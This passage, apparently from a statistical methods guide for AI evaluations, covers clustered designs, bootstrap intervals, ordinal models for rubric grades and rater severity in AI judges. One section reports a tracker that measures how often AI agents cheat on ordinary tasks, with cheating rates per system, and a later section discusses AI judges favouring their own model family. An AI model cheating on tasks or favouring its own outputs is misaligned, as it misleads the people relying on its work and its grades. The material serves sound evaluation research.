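Luettgau and colleagues compared binomial and beta-binomial models on their results from the 165 GAIA tasks, where success rates clustered at 0 and 1. They tested four systems, all since superseded: o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview. They ran o1 and o3-mini at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a system reasons before it acts. Of the 11,650 observations, 4,632 were for o1, 4,664 for o3-mini, 1,565 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 789, or about five per task, for GPT-4.5-preview.

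The team fitted three models. The first was a binomial model with terms for system, difficulty level, reasoning effort and task. The second was a beta-binomial model with the same terms, and the third was a binomial model without reasoning effort. The team ranked them by the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new results based on its fit to the data, with a penalty for flexibility. The beta-binomial model ranked best.

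Luettgau and colleagues attribute this to the binomial model not giving each task its own success probability. Their equations suggest a narrower explanation, because all three models already include a random effect for task. The beta distribution adds a separate probability for each combination of system, task and effort setting. Its better fit is evidence that a system's overall performance and a task's overall difficulty do not fully predict how that system does on that task.

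The comparison is weaker evidence for the beta distribution in particular, because none of the three models had a normally distributed random effect for each system-task pair. A model with that effect might have fitted just as well. A normal distribution on the log-odds scale can also concentrate success probabilities near 0 and 1 if it is wide enough, as in the invented case, where ω is 2.7.

The team also took the ranking as evidence that reasoning effort improves results. But the top-ranked model adds a beta distribution as well as reasoning effort, and the beta distribution alone could account for its lead. The estimated effects of effort are more direct evidence. They were clearly positive for o3-mini at all three difficulty levels, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not hard ones.

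Luettgau and colleagues recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations generally. This is a sensible default when there are repeated attempts, since the model has only one more parameter than a binomial model and reduces to it when there is no extra variation. However, it cannot make up for an uninformative test. They note that tasks that systems always pass or always fail do little to tell those systems apart.

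### Prompt families

Tasks can themselves be clustered, as when an evaluator writes ten variants of one problem. The logistic mixed model then needs another random effect v for the family f:

ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x + u_j + v_f

In the software notation introduced earlier, the two random effects are written as `(1 | Family) + (1 | Prompt)`. The number of families now limits how precisely we can estimate results on new problems, as the number of tasks did before.

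Qiu measured the effect of drawing several problems from the same template on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with changed names and numbers. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every problem many times, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from the results. The average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so a second variant added little information. The usual 95% interval, which treats the problems as independent, was equally wide in both cases, so its width did not reflect the difference. It contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% with ten.

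Other groupings matter much less. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and for a typical system only about 3% of the variance in results was between repositories. But the standard deviation of the score was still 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. Qiu calculated that the 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 random ones.

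The simple design effect can be inaccurate when a test uses much of the available pool of templates. For ten templates with ten variants each, Qiu's formula 1 + 9 × 0.74 predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times that of the spread-out design, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The spread-out design covered a large share of all the templates, so its results varied less between draws than the formula assumes. Correcting for the limited pool raises the prediction to 3.5.

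Results within a group can be highly correlated for different reasons. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty level. Although the problems in each group had no common source, drawing all problems from 12 of the 35 groups made scores much more variable, roughly as the formula predicted. This happened because the mix of easy and hard problems changed from draw to draw, and the extra variability disappeared when Qiu kept the mix constant. An evaluator should therefore hold this mix constant before measuring the correlation within families.

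### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

An analyst who only needs an error bar for an average can often do without a mixed-effects model. Miller brought clustered standard errors into the discussion of AI evaluations in 2024, though statisticians had used them for decades. For N results with an overall average ȳ, the calculation is

SE = √(Σ (sum of the deviations from ȳ within each cluster)²)/N

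The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring the sum, so similar results within a cluster increase the standard error. In the invented example, with tasks as clusters, it gives the same 4.7 points as the average over tasks. It requires no estimate of ρ and no assumption about how difficulty is distributed. For Anthropic's systems, the design effects are about 9 on DROP, 3.5 on MGSM and 1.2 on RACE-H, calculated by squaring the ratio of Miller's clustered to unclustered standard errors.

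Software for these analyses is available. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that uses only long-established methods to compute clustered standard errors and comparisons paired by question from a table of individual results.

Luettgau and colleagues object that Miller's error bars and significance tests need plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make a similar case in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. By the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed, and the usual error bars rely on this. Bowyer and colleagues find that these error bars work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but are usually far too small for specialized benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred.

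For example, if a system passes 20 tasks out of 20, the estimated variance is 1 × 0 = 0, so the error bar has no width. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely gives a 95% interval from 84% to 99.9%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend such Bayesian methods and some non-Bayesian alternatives. When tasks are repeated, only independent tasks count towards "a few hundred". The invented evaluation has 600 coding attempts per system, but its sample size for this purpose is 60.

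The cluster bootstrap avoids the assumption of normality. The analyst draws 60 tasks at random with replacement from the original 60, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps all the attempts for each drawn task and computes the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. Drawing individual attempts instead would break up the clusters and produce the error of 2.0 points again.

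The bootstrap also needs enough clusters. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contains the same repository and the interval has no width.

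A mixed-effects model fitted to the same few clusters also has too little information, unless its priors supply some. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates, this raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and 94% to 95% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for planning as results from ten.

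The method worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. An evaluator who reports such a score needs to validate the correction separately.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each system's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The score is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The scenarios belong to 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

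Faisal does not give the number of variants, so the total number of runs is unclear. It cannot be 25 × 5 = 125 with equal weights, because one cheating run would then give 0.8% and two would give 1.6%, making 1.1% impossible. Without the total, we can't calculate the design effect. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, the same as for roughly 140 independent runs. With 500 actual runs, for example, the design effect would be 3.6.

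For a given cheating rate p, the number of scenarios is enough to set an upper limit on the standard error. Scenarios vary most when a system cheats in every run of some and in no run of the others. With 25 scenarios, the standard error for new scenarios is then about √(p(1−p)/25), however many runs there are. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gives a worst-case error of 9.7 points. If all scenarios in an environment behaved identically, there would in effect be 11 independent units, and the error would be about 15 points. The 62-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra is several times larger than either figure.

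The order at the top of the ranking is much less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are 0.3 points apart, and a change of 7.5 percentage points in the cheating rate on one of the 25 scenarios would close the gap. For systems further apart, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, comparing their rates scenario by scenario would show how certain the order is. Separate intervals for the two systems don't account for the correlation between their results, which arises because both faced the same scenarios.

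## Modelling rubric grades with latent thresholds

A rubric with grades from 1 to 5 has four boundaries between grades, compared with one in a pass/fail test. If system A averages 4.2 on the written answers in the invented evaluation and system B averages 3.8, the gap of 0.4 is hard to interpret because the steps between grades may not be equal. The cumulative model uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them.

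### From a latent quality to a grade

The model assumes that a rater forms an impression of an answer's quality on a continuous scale, then converts it to a grade from 1 to 5. The scale is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. Four cutpoints, c₁ to c₄, divide it into five ranges, one for each grade. The rater gives a 1 if the impression is below c₁, a 2 if it is between c₁ and c₂, and so on up to a 5 if it is above c₄.

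The impression is η + ε, where η is the linear predictor and ε is random noise. The grade is k or lower when η + ε is at most c_k, or in other words when ε is at most c_k − η. If ε follows the standard logistic distribution, this gives

logit P(grade ≤ k) = c_k − η

where logit is another name for the log-odds. Because of the minus sign, a higher η makes low grades less likely. Some software uses a plus sign instead, which reverses the sign of every coefficient. The probability of a single grade comes from subtraction:

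P(grade = k) = P(grade ≤ k) − P(grade ≤ k−1)

With only one cutpoint, this is the logistic model for passes and failures.

For system i and prompt j, the linear predictor for the written answers is

η_ij = βx_i + u_j + v_ij

Here x_i and u_j have the same meaning as in the logistic mixed model. All three raters grade each answer, so this model also needs a random effect v_ij for the answer. Without it, three high grades for one excellent answer would count as three independent signs that the system is good. The next section adds terms for differences in severity between raters.

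Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal models for psychologists, point out that the coefficients keep their meaning even when the grades are hard to understand as slices of a continuous latent quality. On the logit scale, β is the change in the log-odds of exceeding any given grade.

### Logit, probit and the arbitrary scale

The probit version of the model gives ε a standard normal distribution instead of a logistic one. Bürkner and Vuorre illustrate it with cutpoints at −1 and 1 and η at 0. The normal distribution has 84% of its mass below 1 and 16% below −1, so the middle grade has a probability of 68%.

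The probit and logit models usually fit about equally well, but a logit coefficient is typically 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as the probit coefficient for the same data, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1.81 in the logit model and 1 in the probit model. A probit coefficient of 0.3 shifts the latent variable by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise.

The latent scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to η and to every cutpoint leaves c_k − η unchanged, so data can't distinguish the two versions, and the linear predictor above therefore has no intercept β₀. The scale has no natural unit either, since doubling η, the cutpoints and the noise changes no probability. Software therefore fixes the standard deviation of the noise. η = 1 on one rubric can't be compared directly with η = 1 on another, and putting grades on a common scale with passes or incidents requires further assumptions.

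Distances between cutpoints can be interpreted relative to the noise. Bürkner and Vuorre fitted a probit model to 829 Americans' answers on whether the government should fund stem-cell research, and the cutpoints were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57. "Probably not fund" therefore covered 0.61 units of the latent scale and "probably fund" covered 1.21, whereas coding the answers 1 to 4 gives both the same width.

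### A worked example with four cutpoints

Suppose the cutpoints for the written answers are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. At η = 1, the probability of a grade of 2 or lower has a logit of −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so it is 18.2%. The probability of a 1 has a logit of −2 − 1 = −3, so it is 4.7%. The difference, 13.5%, is the probability of a 2. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| η | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Mean grade |
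|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 25.8% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 11.9% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 3.66 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 31.8% | 50.0% | 4.22 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 19.3% | 73.1% | 4.62 |

Each row is one latent unit better than the row above, but the mean grade rises by 0.66, then 0.56, then 0.40. The gains shrink because more answers already have a 5 and cannot go higher.

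Comparing mean grades can show a difference that is only an effect of the grading scale. Suppose system A starts at 2 on the latent scale and system B at 0, and more reasoning time improves both by one unit. B's mean grade rises by 0.66 and A's by 0.40. An analyst who compares means would conclude that B benefits more from extra reasoning time, although the latent improvement is the same.

### False alarms, misses and reversals

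Psychologists routinely analyse grades with metric models, which treat neighbouring grades as equally far apart. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed the articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which are ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, gives the number of articles as 68.

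Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows that metric models can find a difference where there is none, miss a real difference, or put two groups in the wrong order. A graph in the paper shows how all three errors arise when groups differ in latent spread as well as latent mean. The cutpoints of the worked example can reproduce these errors. In the table below, A has a latent mean of 2 and the usual noise, while B has twice as much noise.

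| Case | Latent mean of A | Latent mean of B | Mean grade of A | Mean grade of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 2 | 2 | 4.22 | 3.84 |
| Reversal | 2 | 2.5 | 4.22 | 4.02 |
| Miss | 2 | 3.15 | 4.22 | 4.22 |

Extra noise lowers B's mean grade because B's typical grade is closer to 5 than to 1, so an unusually bad answer can lose more points than an unusually good one can gain. More data would not help, since these are the means that unlimited grading would give. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal items, a common remedy, does not solve the problem.

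Whether the reversal is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. B's answers have higher average quality, and 56% of them earn a 5, compared with 50% of A's. But 10% of B's answers earn a 1, compared with 2% of A's, so a company that will send the answers to customers unchecked might reasonably prefer A. The mean grade then reflects a real difference, but it cannot show whether A's answers are better on average or only more consistent in quality.

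Replacing the metric model with a standard cumulative model is not enough, because the cumulative model also assumes equal spread. In the reversal case, its estimates for the systems would be nearly equal, with A slightly ahead.

### How often linear models agree

A common reply is that linear models usually reach the same conclusions when few grades are at the ends of the scale. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, fitted linear and ordinal models to the same data. They had 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, watch clips from a pool of 70 and rate the captions from 1 to 7. The captions came either from the television broadcast or from speech recognition software, with or without a delay. Participants gave 4,832 ratings of caption quality and 4,832 of how much they understood. Both models had crossed random effects for participants and clips.

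Across three pairs of models, both models in the pair led to the same conclusion on 12 of the 13 tests. In the quality ratings, neither the lowest nor the highest grade made up more than 21% of the ratings in any condition. Conclusions also matched for the understanding ratings, where the top grade made up as much as 37%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the 13 effects were so strong that both models gave p-values below 0.001, and almost any reasonable method would have found them. The only result that changed was from the one borderline test, for whether the joint effect of caption source and delay depended on a viewer's hearing status. Its adjusted p-value fell from 0.056 in the linear model to 0.018 in the cumulative one.

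A simulation study, *Power Properties of Ordinal Regression Models for Likert Type Data*, also gives some support to simple methods. It compared pairs of small samples of five-point grades. The ordinal probit model was the most likely to detect a difference, as expected with data generated from that model. The t test, which treats grades as measurements, was more likely to detect a difference than the Wilcoxon test, which uses only ranks, even when the grades were skewed.

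In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) argue for using cumulative models instead of tests that assume equal steps between ratings. They reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data made this assumption, while only ten analyses used a cumulative model. They also reanalysed a virtual-reality training experiment in which the original researchers had found no differences in any of nine workload ratings. Cumulative models gave significant differences between two training methods for physical demand (p = 0.019) and stress (p = 0.037).

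However, part of this contrast may come from the choice of tests. For each rating, the original analysis tested whether the four training methods differed at all, while the reanalysis compared three of them separately with the fourth. With nine ratings, that makes 27 comparisons, of which we would expect one or two to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The reanalysis shows that the choice of statistical method can change a conclusion, but not that the new conclusion is right.

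AI judges can give grades near the top of the scale, where linear models are least reliable. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges graded simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.5 gave an average overall grade of 4.48, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 4.88. With the cutpoints from the worked example, a system with a mean grade of 4.88 could improve by a full latent unit and its mean would rise by less than 0.1.

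A linear model is fairly safe when the grades are away from the ends of the scale and the difference is large. But an analyst can't confirm this without fitting an ordinal model, and Bürkner and Vuorre, following Liddell and Kruschke, argue that the analyst may as well use its results.

### Subtracting grades before modelling them

An ordinal model does little to avoid treating grades as equally spaced if the analyst has already subtracted one grade from another. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, had 150 people grade answers written by therapists and by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. For each question they subtracted the therapist's grade from the LLM's, then fitted a cumulative mixed model to the differences. The coefficient for Gemini relative to ChatGPT was −1.16, an odds ratio of about 0.31, so the odds of a difference more favourable to the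 LLM were about a third as high for Gemini as for ChatGPT. This figure applies to participants who had never had therapy, because the model lets the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT vary with experience of therapy.

Subtracting one grade from another treats the gap between 5 and 4 as equal to the gap between 2 and 1, the assumption that ordinal models are meant to avoid. Syiem and Velloso raise the same objection to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Many researchers choose this test for its weak assumptions, but it subtracts paired scores before ranking the differences.

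In the study by Wang and colleagues, each LLM answered a different set of 30 questions, but the model they describe has random effects only for participants, not for questions. Some of the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT may therefore come from the questions, and the standard error of 0.38 is probably too small. Fitting a model to a table with one row per grade, with a fixed effect for the author of the answer and random effects for participants, questions and answers, would avoid both problems. Wang and colleagues also surveyed 23 therapists but did not fit the model to the therapists' grades, because the sample was too small to estimate so many coefficients.

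### The proportional-odds assumption

The standard logit model uses the same β at every cutpoint, which is called the proportional-odds assumption. If β is 0.7, B has about twice A's odds of earning more than a 1, more than a 2, and so on up to earning a 5. The assumption would fail if B were better than A at avoiding terrible answers but no better at producing excellent ones.

A simple check is to turn the grades into pass/fail results at each cutpoint and fit a separate logistic model to each set. The four coefficients should be about equal. The Brant test, which Syiem and Velloso recommend among other checks, formalises this comparison. In the reversal case above, the coefficients for B relative to A would be −1.75, −1.00, −0.50 and 0.25. The steady trend is typical of unequal spread, and the change of sign means that no single number can describe the difference between the systems.

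Another check is to add terms that relax the proportional odds assumption and see whether the fit improves. Christensen demonstrates this on two datasets in *nominal_test*, a manual page for the R package "ordinal". Wine ratings show no evidence against the assumption. In a survey of housing satisfaction, the spread of the latent variable depends on how much contact residents have with each other, which violates the assumption.

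The size of a departure from proportional odds matters more than its p-value. With thousands of grades, a test will flag differences in effects across cutpoints that are too small to matter, and with a few dozen it will miss large ones. The Brant test also assumes independent grades, so it can give false alarms when several raters grade the same answer.

### Unequal spread and category-specific effects

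If the coefficients show a steady trend, the natural remedy is to let each system have its own latent spread σ:

logit P(grade ≤ k) = (c_k − η)/σ

The analyst fixes σ at 1 for system A and estimates it for B, which adds only one parameter. The estimate also shows whether one system's answers are more erratic than the other's. Bürkner and Vuorre advise allowing for unequal spread whenever it is theoretically possible, which they say it usually is.

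Category-specific effects are more flexible. They replace β with a separate coefficient β_k for each cutpoint, so B can differ from A in any pattern. *Regression Models for Ordinal Data*, the manual for the same R package, calls these nominal effects, or partial proportional odds when only some predictors have them.

In a cumulative model, cutpoints that shift separately can cross, which gives a grade a negative probability. Take c₂ = −0.5 and c₃ = 0.5 from the worked example, with β₂ = −1 and β₃ = 1. The probability of a grade of 2 or lower is then 62%, but the probability of 3 or lower is 38%, so a grade of 3 has a probability of −24%. If system is the only predictor with category-specific effects, each system gets its own set of cutpoints, and the fitted cutpoints stay in order. They can cross when there are several such predictors, or a continuous one such as prompt length.

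The stem-cell survey shows how hard it can be to choose between unequal spread and category-specific effects. Among religious liberals, 42% chose "definitely fund", compared with 26% of moderates, but about the same share of each group chose "definitely not fund" (8% and 9%). A standard probit model estimates that liberals are shifted 0.31 towards support. If the model allows unequal spread, the shift is 0.41 and the liberals' latent standard deviation is 1.26 times the moderates'. If it allows category-specific effects instead, the only clear difference is that liberals are more likely to choose "definitely fund" over "probably fund".

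Bürkner and Vuorre compared how well four models would predict new answers, using a score for which lower is better. All four scored between 2,039 and 2,044, so there was little reason in the data to prefer one. They chose the model with unequal spread partly because it was simpler and made more theoretical sense. When models score this similarly, an evaluator can report the fitted grade probabilities for each system, which depend less on the choice of model than the coefficients do.

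### Adjacent-category models

Bürkner and Vuorre used an adjacent-category model for the category-specific effects because it cannot produce negative probabilities. In its logit form, this model compares each grade only with the next one up:

ln[P(grade = k+1)/P(grade = k)] = η − c_k

Coefficients from the two models are not interchangeable. In a cumulative model, a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of exceeding any given grade by e, or about 2.7. In an adjacent-category model, it multiplies the odds of a 5 over a 4 by e, and the odds of a 5 over a 1 by e⁴, or about 55. The cutpoints also have different meanings, and in an adjacent-category model they need not be in order, which matters when analysts use such models to study raters.

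The cumulative model is the more natural choice for rubric grades because we can easily imagine a rater dividing a continuous impression into ranges. Bürkner and Vuorre see no such process behind the adjacent-category model, but value it for its convenient mathematics and category-specific effects. Some agent tasks suit neither model. If an agent earns a 3 only after completing the stages for a 1 and a 2, a sequential model matches the scoring process more closely because it estimates the chance of passing each stage.

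### Empty grades

Raters often leave part of a scale unused. In the virtual-reality experiment, 102 people rated how useful the training was, and only one gave a 1. A cumulative model with shared cutpoints can still be fitted when some groups don't use a grade, because it estimates that grade's boundaries from the groups that do. But the lowest cutpoint in the experiment was estimated less precisely than the highest, with a standard error of 0.44 compared with 0.24.

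If no rater ever gives a 2, the data cannot separate the cutpoints on either side of it, and the analyst can drop the grade. The model uses only the order of the grades, so relabelling 3, 4 and 5 as 2, 3 and 4 changes nothing else. A more serious problem arises if every answer from one system earns a 5, because the best-fitting coefficient for that system is then infinite. The analyst needs a Bayesian prior or a similar constraint to get a usable estimate. Estimates of category-specific effects are especially fragile because they require enough grades on both sides of each cutpoint for every system.

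### Merging grades and reducing them to pass/fail

Merging two neighbouring grades in a cumulative model removes a cutpoint and leaves the meaning of β unchanged. The cost is precision. For a small difference between two systems with equal numbers of independent grades, the precision of the estimated β (one divided by its variance) is proportional to

1 − Σp_k³

where p_k is the share of answers with grade k. The table applies this to the grades expected at η = 0 in the worked example.

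| Grading | Grades needed to match 100 on the full scale |
|---|---|
| All five grades | 100 |
| Three grades: 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 108 |
| Pass at 4 or higher | 134 |
| Pass only at 5 | 301 |

Merging the outer grades loses little information here, but reducing the grades to pass or fail loses about a quarter of it when the pass mark is near the middle. A pass mark at the top loses two thirds, because only 12% of answers reach it. The study of AI peer reviewers described earlier recorded only whether a comment reached the top level of significance, so it may have lost a similar share, depending on how many comments reached that level. In an adjacent-category model, merging grades also changes what the coefficients mean.

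The choice of pass mark can decide which system wins. In the reversal case, B leads by 56% to 50% if only a 5 counts as a pass, but A leads by 82% to 73% if a 4 is enough. Evaluators who choose the mark after seeing the results can therefore choose the winner, so they should set it in advance and for a practical reason, such as a rule that only answers graded 4 or higher go to customers. The analyst can still fit the model to all five grades and use it to calculate the probability of a 4 or higher. If the model fits well, this gives the pass rate needed for the decision and keeps the information in the individual grades.

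## Separating rater severity from the quality of what is rated

The cumulative model of the written answers has terms for the system, the prompt and the answer, but none for the rater, so a low grade can mean a poor answer or a strict rater. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges graded 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. All 12 correlated about equally well with human grades (0.47 to 0.56), because taking 200 points off every grade doesn't change a correlation.

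### Severity

Severity is a rater's tendency to grade lower than other raters would grade the same output. The simplest rater term subtracts a severity s_r for each rater r:

η_ijr = βx_i + u_j + v_ij − s_r

With the cutpoints from the earlier worked example, an answer at η = 1 gets a mean grade of 3.66 from a rater of average severity and 3.00 from a rater whose severity is 1.

If every rater grades every answer, a strict rater is equally strict with both systems and the comparison stays fair. The severity term is still worth including, because a model without it treats the differences between raters as noise and underestimates β. If the three raters' severities are −1, 0 and 1, it underestimates β by roughly a tenth. The term matters more when grades are missing or raters grade different answers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it keeps one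 system from outranking another just because its judge is more lenient.

To estimate severities, the model needs answers that link the raters, directly or indirectly. If raters 1 and 2 both score the same twenty answers, and raters 2 and 3 both score another twenty, the model can compare rater 1 with rater 3 through rater 2, though less precisely.

### Favouritism and disagreement over prompts

A rater may also be strict with one system and lenient with another. The model can allow for this with a term f_ri for each pairing of rater and system. The usual worry is that an AI judge will favour answers from its own LLM family. Dubois and colleagues use such a term to look for this bias in simulated grades from a human expert and two AI judges.

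Human grades help show how much each judge favours its own model family. Suppose a judge built on system A's LLM places A's answers 0.8 above B's on the latent scale, and a judge built on B's LLM places them only 0.2 above. The judges differ by 0.6, and either one's bias could account for the whole difference. If an impartial human rater puts the gap at 0.5, each judge favours its own family by 0.3.

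A real judge's severity can change with the rubric and may also depend on whose work it is grading. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four LLMs write diabetes treatment recommendations and then grade all of them from 0 to 100. Gemma-4 graded its own recommendations 0.9 points higher than the other models' without a rubric and 4.4 points lower with one. These gaps may partly reflect real differences in quality, because the recommendations themselves differed. The rubric also changed how severe Gemma-4 was relative to Qwen-3.5. Without a rubric, Gemma-4 graded 11.5 to 14.7 points higher across the seven evaluation questions. With one, the gap nearly vanished on two questions and reversed on the other five, by as much as 7.1 points. An estimate of a judge's severity therefore applies only to the instructions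 the judge had.

A rater's severity can also vary by prompt. For example, a rater who knows chemistry may be stricter than others only on chemistry prompts. A term g_rj for each pairing of rater and prompt captures this, but only if each rater grades at least two answers to the same prompt. If a rater grades only one, the model cannot separate their severity on that prompt from their severity on that particular answer.

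An analyst can separate a rater's lasting opinion of an answer from random inconsistency only if the rater grades that answer more than once. This is easy with AI judges, as long as each repeat is a new judgment. When Anand (2026) asked judges to regrade answers in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the software relaying the requests at first returned stored copies of the earlier replies 99.8% of the time. An analyst who missed this would have thought the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

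Rater terms can also explain poor agreement. In another simulation, Dubois and colleagues found that Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was below zero. It rose substantially when they removed each grader's severity from the predicted grades, because the graders mostly agreed on which answers were better but disagreed on how high to grade them. All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about how real judges grade.

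### Rater-specific cutpoints

Some raters give mostly 3s and 4s, while others use the whole scale. Severity cannot describe this difference, because it moves all of a rater's grades in the same direction. Giving each rater a separate set of cutpoints can:

logit P(grade ≤ k) = c_rk − η

A rater who avoids extreme grades has a low first cutpoint and a high last one. When each rater has their own cutpoints, the severity term s_r is redundant, because raising all of a rater's cutpoints by 1 has the same effect as a severity of 1. The analyst has to either drop s_r or require each rater's cutpoint shifts to average zero.

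Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use separate cutpoints for people and an AI judge. They assume the judge's latent score is a stretched or compressed version of the human one, plus adjustments for features such as answer length. A small set of human grades is enough to fit the model, which then converts the judge's grades into predicted human grades. For six AI judges on two benchmarks, the converted grades agreed better with human grades than the original ones did.

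The table lists what each term requires and what the invented evaluation offers.

| Term | Overlap needed | In the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Answers that link the raters | All three raters grade the same 80 answers |
| Rater-by-system favouritism | Each rater grades both systems on many prompts | 40 answers from each system per rater |
| Rater-by-prompt disagreement | Each rater grades two or more answers per prompt | Two answers per prompt, the minimum |
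| Rater-specific cutpoints | Shared answers of widely varying quality, with every grade used repeatedly | About ten 1s and ten 5s per rater if η is near 0 |

The invented evaluation has ample data to estimate the severity term and enough to estimate how each of the three raters treats the two systems. Estimates of rater-by-prompt terms and separate cutpoints would be imprecise.

### Nine AI raters on a scale built for people

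Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared AI and human raters with a many-facet Rasch model, a type of model that educational researchers use to adjust for strict and lenient examiners. The "facets" are the things that influence a rating, such as the rater and the question. For rater j, comment n and survey question i, the model is

ln(p_k/p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

where p_k is the probability of response k. The comment's hatefulness is θ_n, and δ_i is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment must be to get a high response. The rater's severity is α_j, and τ_k is the threshold between responses k−1 and k. This is an adjacent-category model.

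The human ratings came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments. The questions ranged from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

An initial scale built from the AI ratings alone ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The scales differed most on the most serious questions, where the AI raters needed much more extreme comments to agree. For example, 65% of the human raters called a comment that used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the AI raters.

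To compare severities, Sachdeva and Boudol then fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings. Without such an anchor, each scale has its own arbitrary zero. This is the case in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries.

All nine AI raters were less severe than the median person. Higher responses indicate more hateful content, so less severe raters tend to rate comments as more hateful. Severity was −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B. This difference of 0.58 gives GPT-OSS 120B about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing a response one step more hateful. These estimates are based on only 70 comments, though each had more than 200 human ratings.

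A single severity estimate per rater hides variation by question, target group and question order. Relative to their overall severity, all nine LLMs were more likely to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. They were also more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful. Of 126 interactions between rater and target group, 82 were statistically significant. Asking the questions in reverse order made four of the LLMs significantly more severe.

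There was also a problem with the thresholds, which should rise from each response to the next. When they do not, some response is never the most likely one. For example, if the threshold between responses 1 and 2 is 1 and the threshold between 2 and 3 is −1, response 2 is never the most likely. When the other terms sum to zero, the probabilities of the three responses are 42%, 16% and 42%. Response 3 becomes the most likely if the comment is more hateful, and response 1 if it is less hateful.

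The AI raters had badly disordered thresholds on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, yet they agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the violence question. This is possible because raters who all jump from one end of the scale to the other agree while making little use of the responses in between. An evaluator who checks only agreement would miss the disordered thresholds. The usual remedy is to merge responses, which was done for several questions in the corpus after human ratings showed similar problems.

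### Should the data fit the model?

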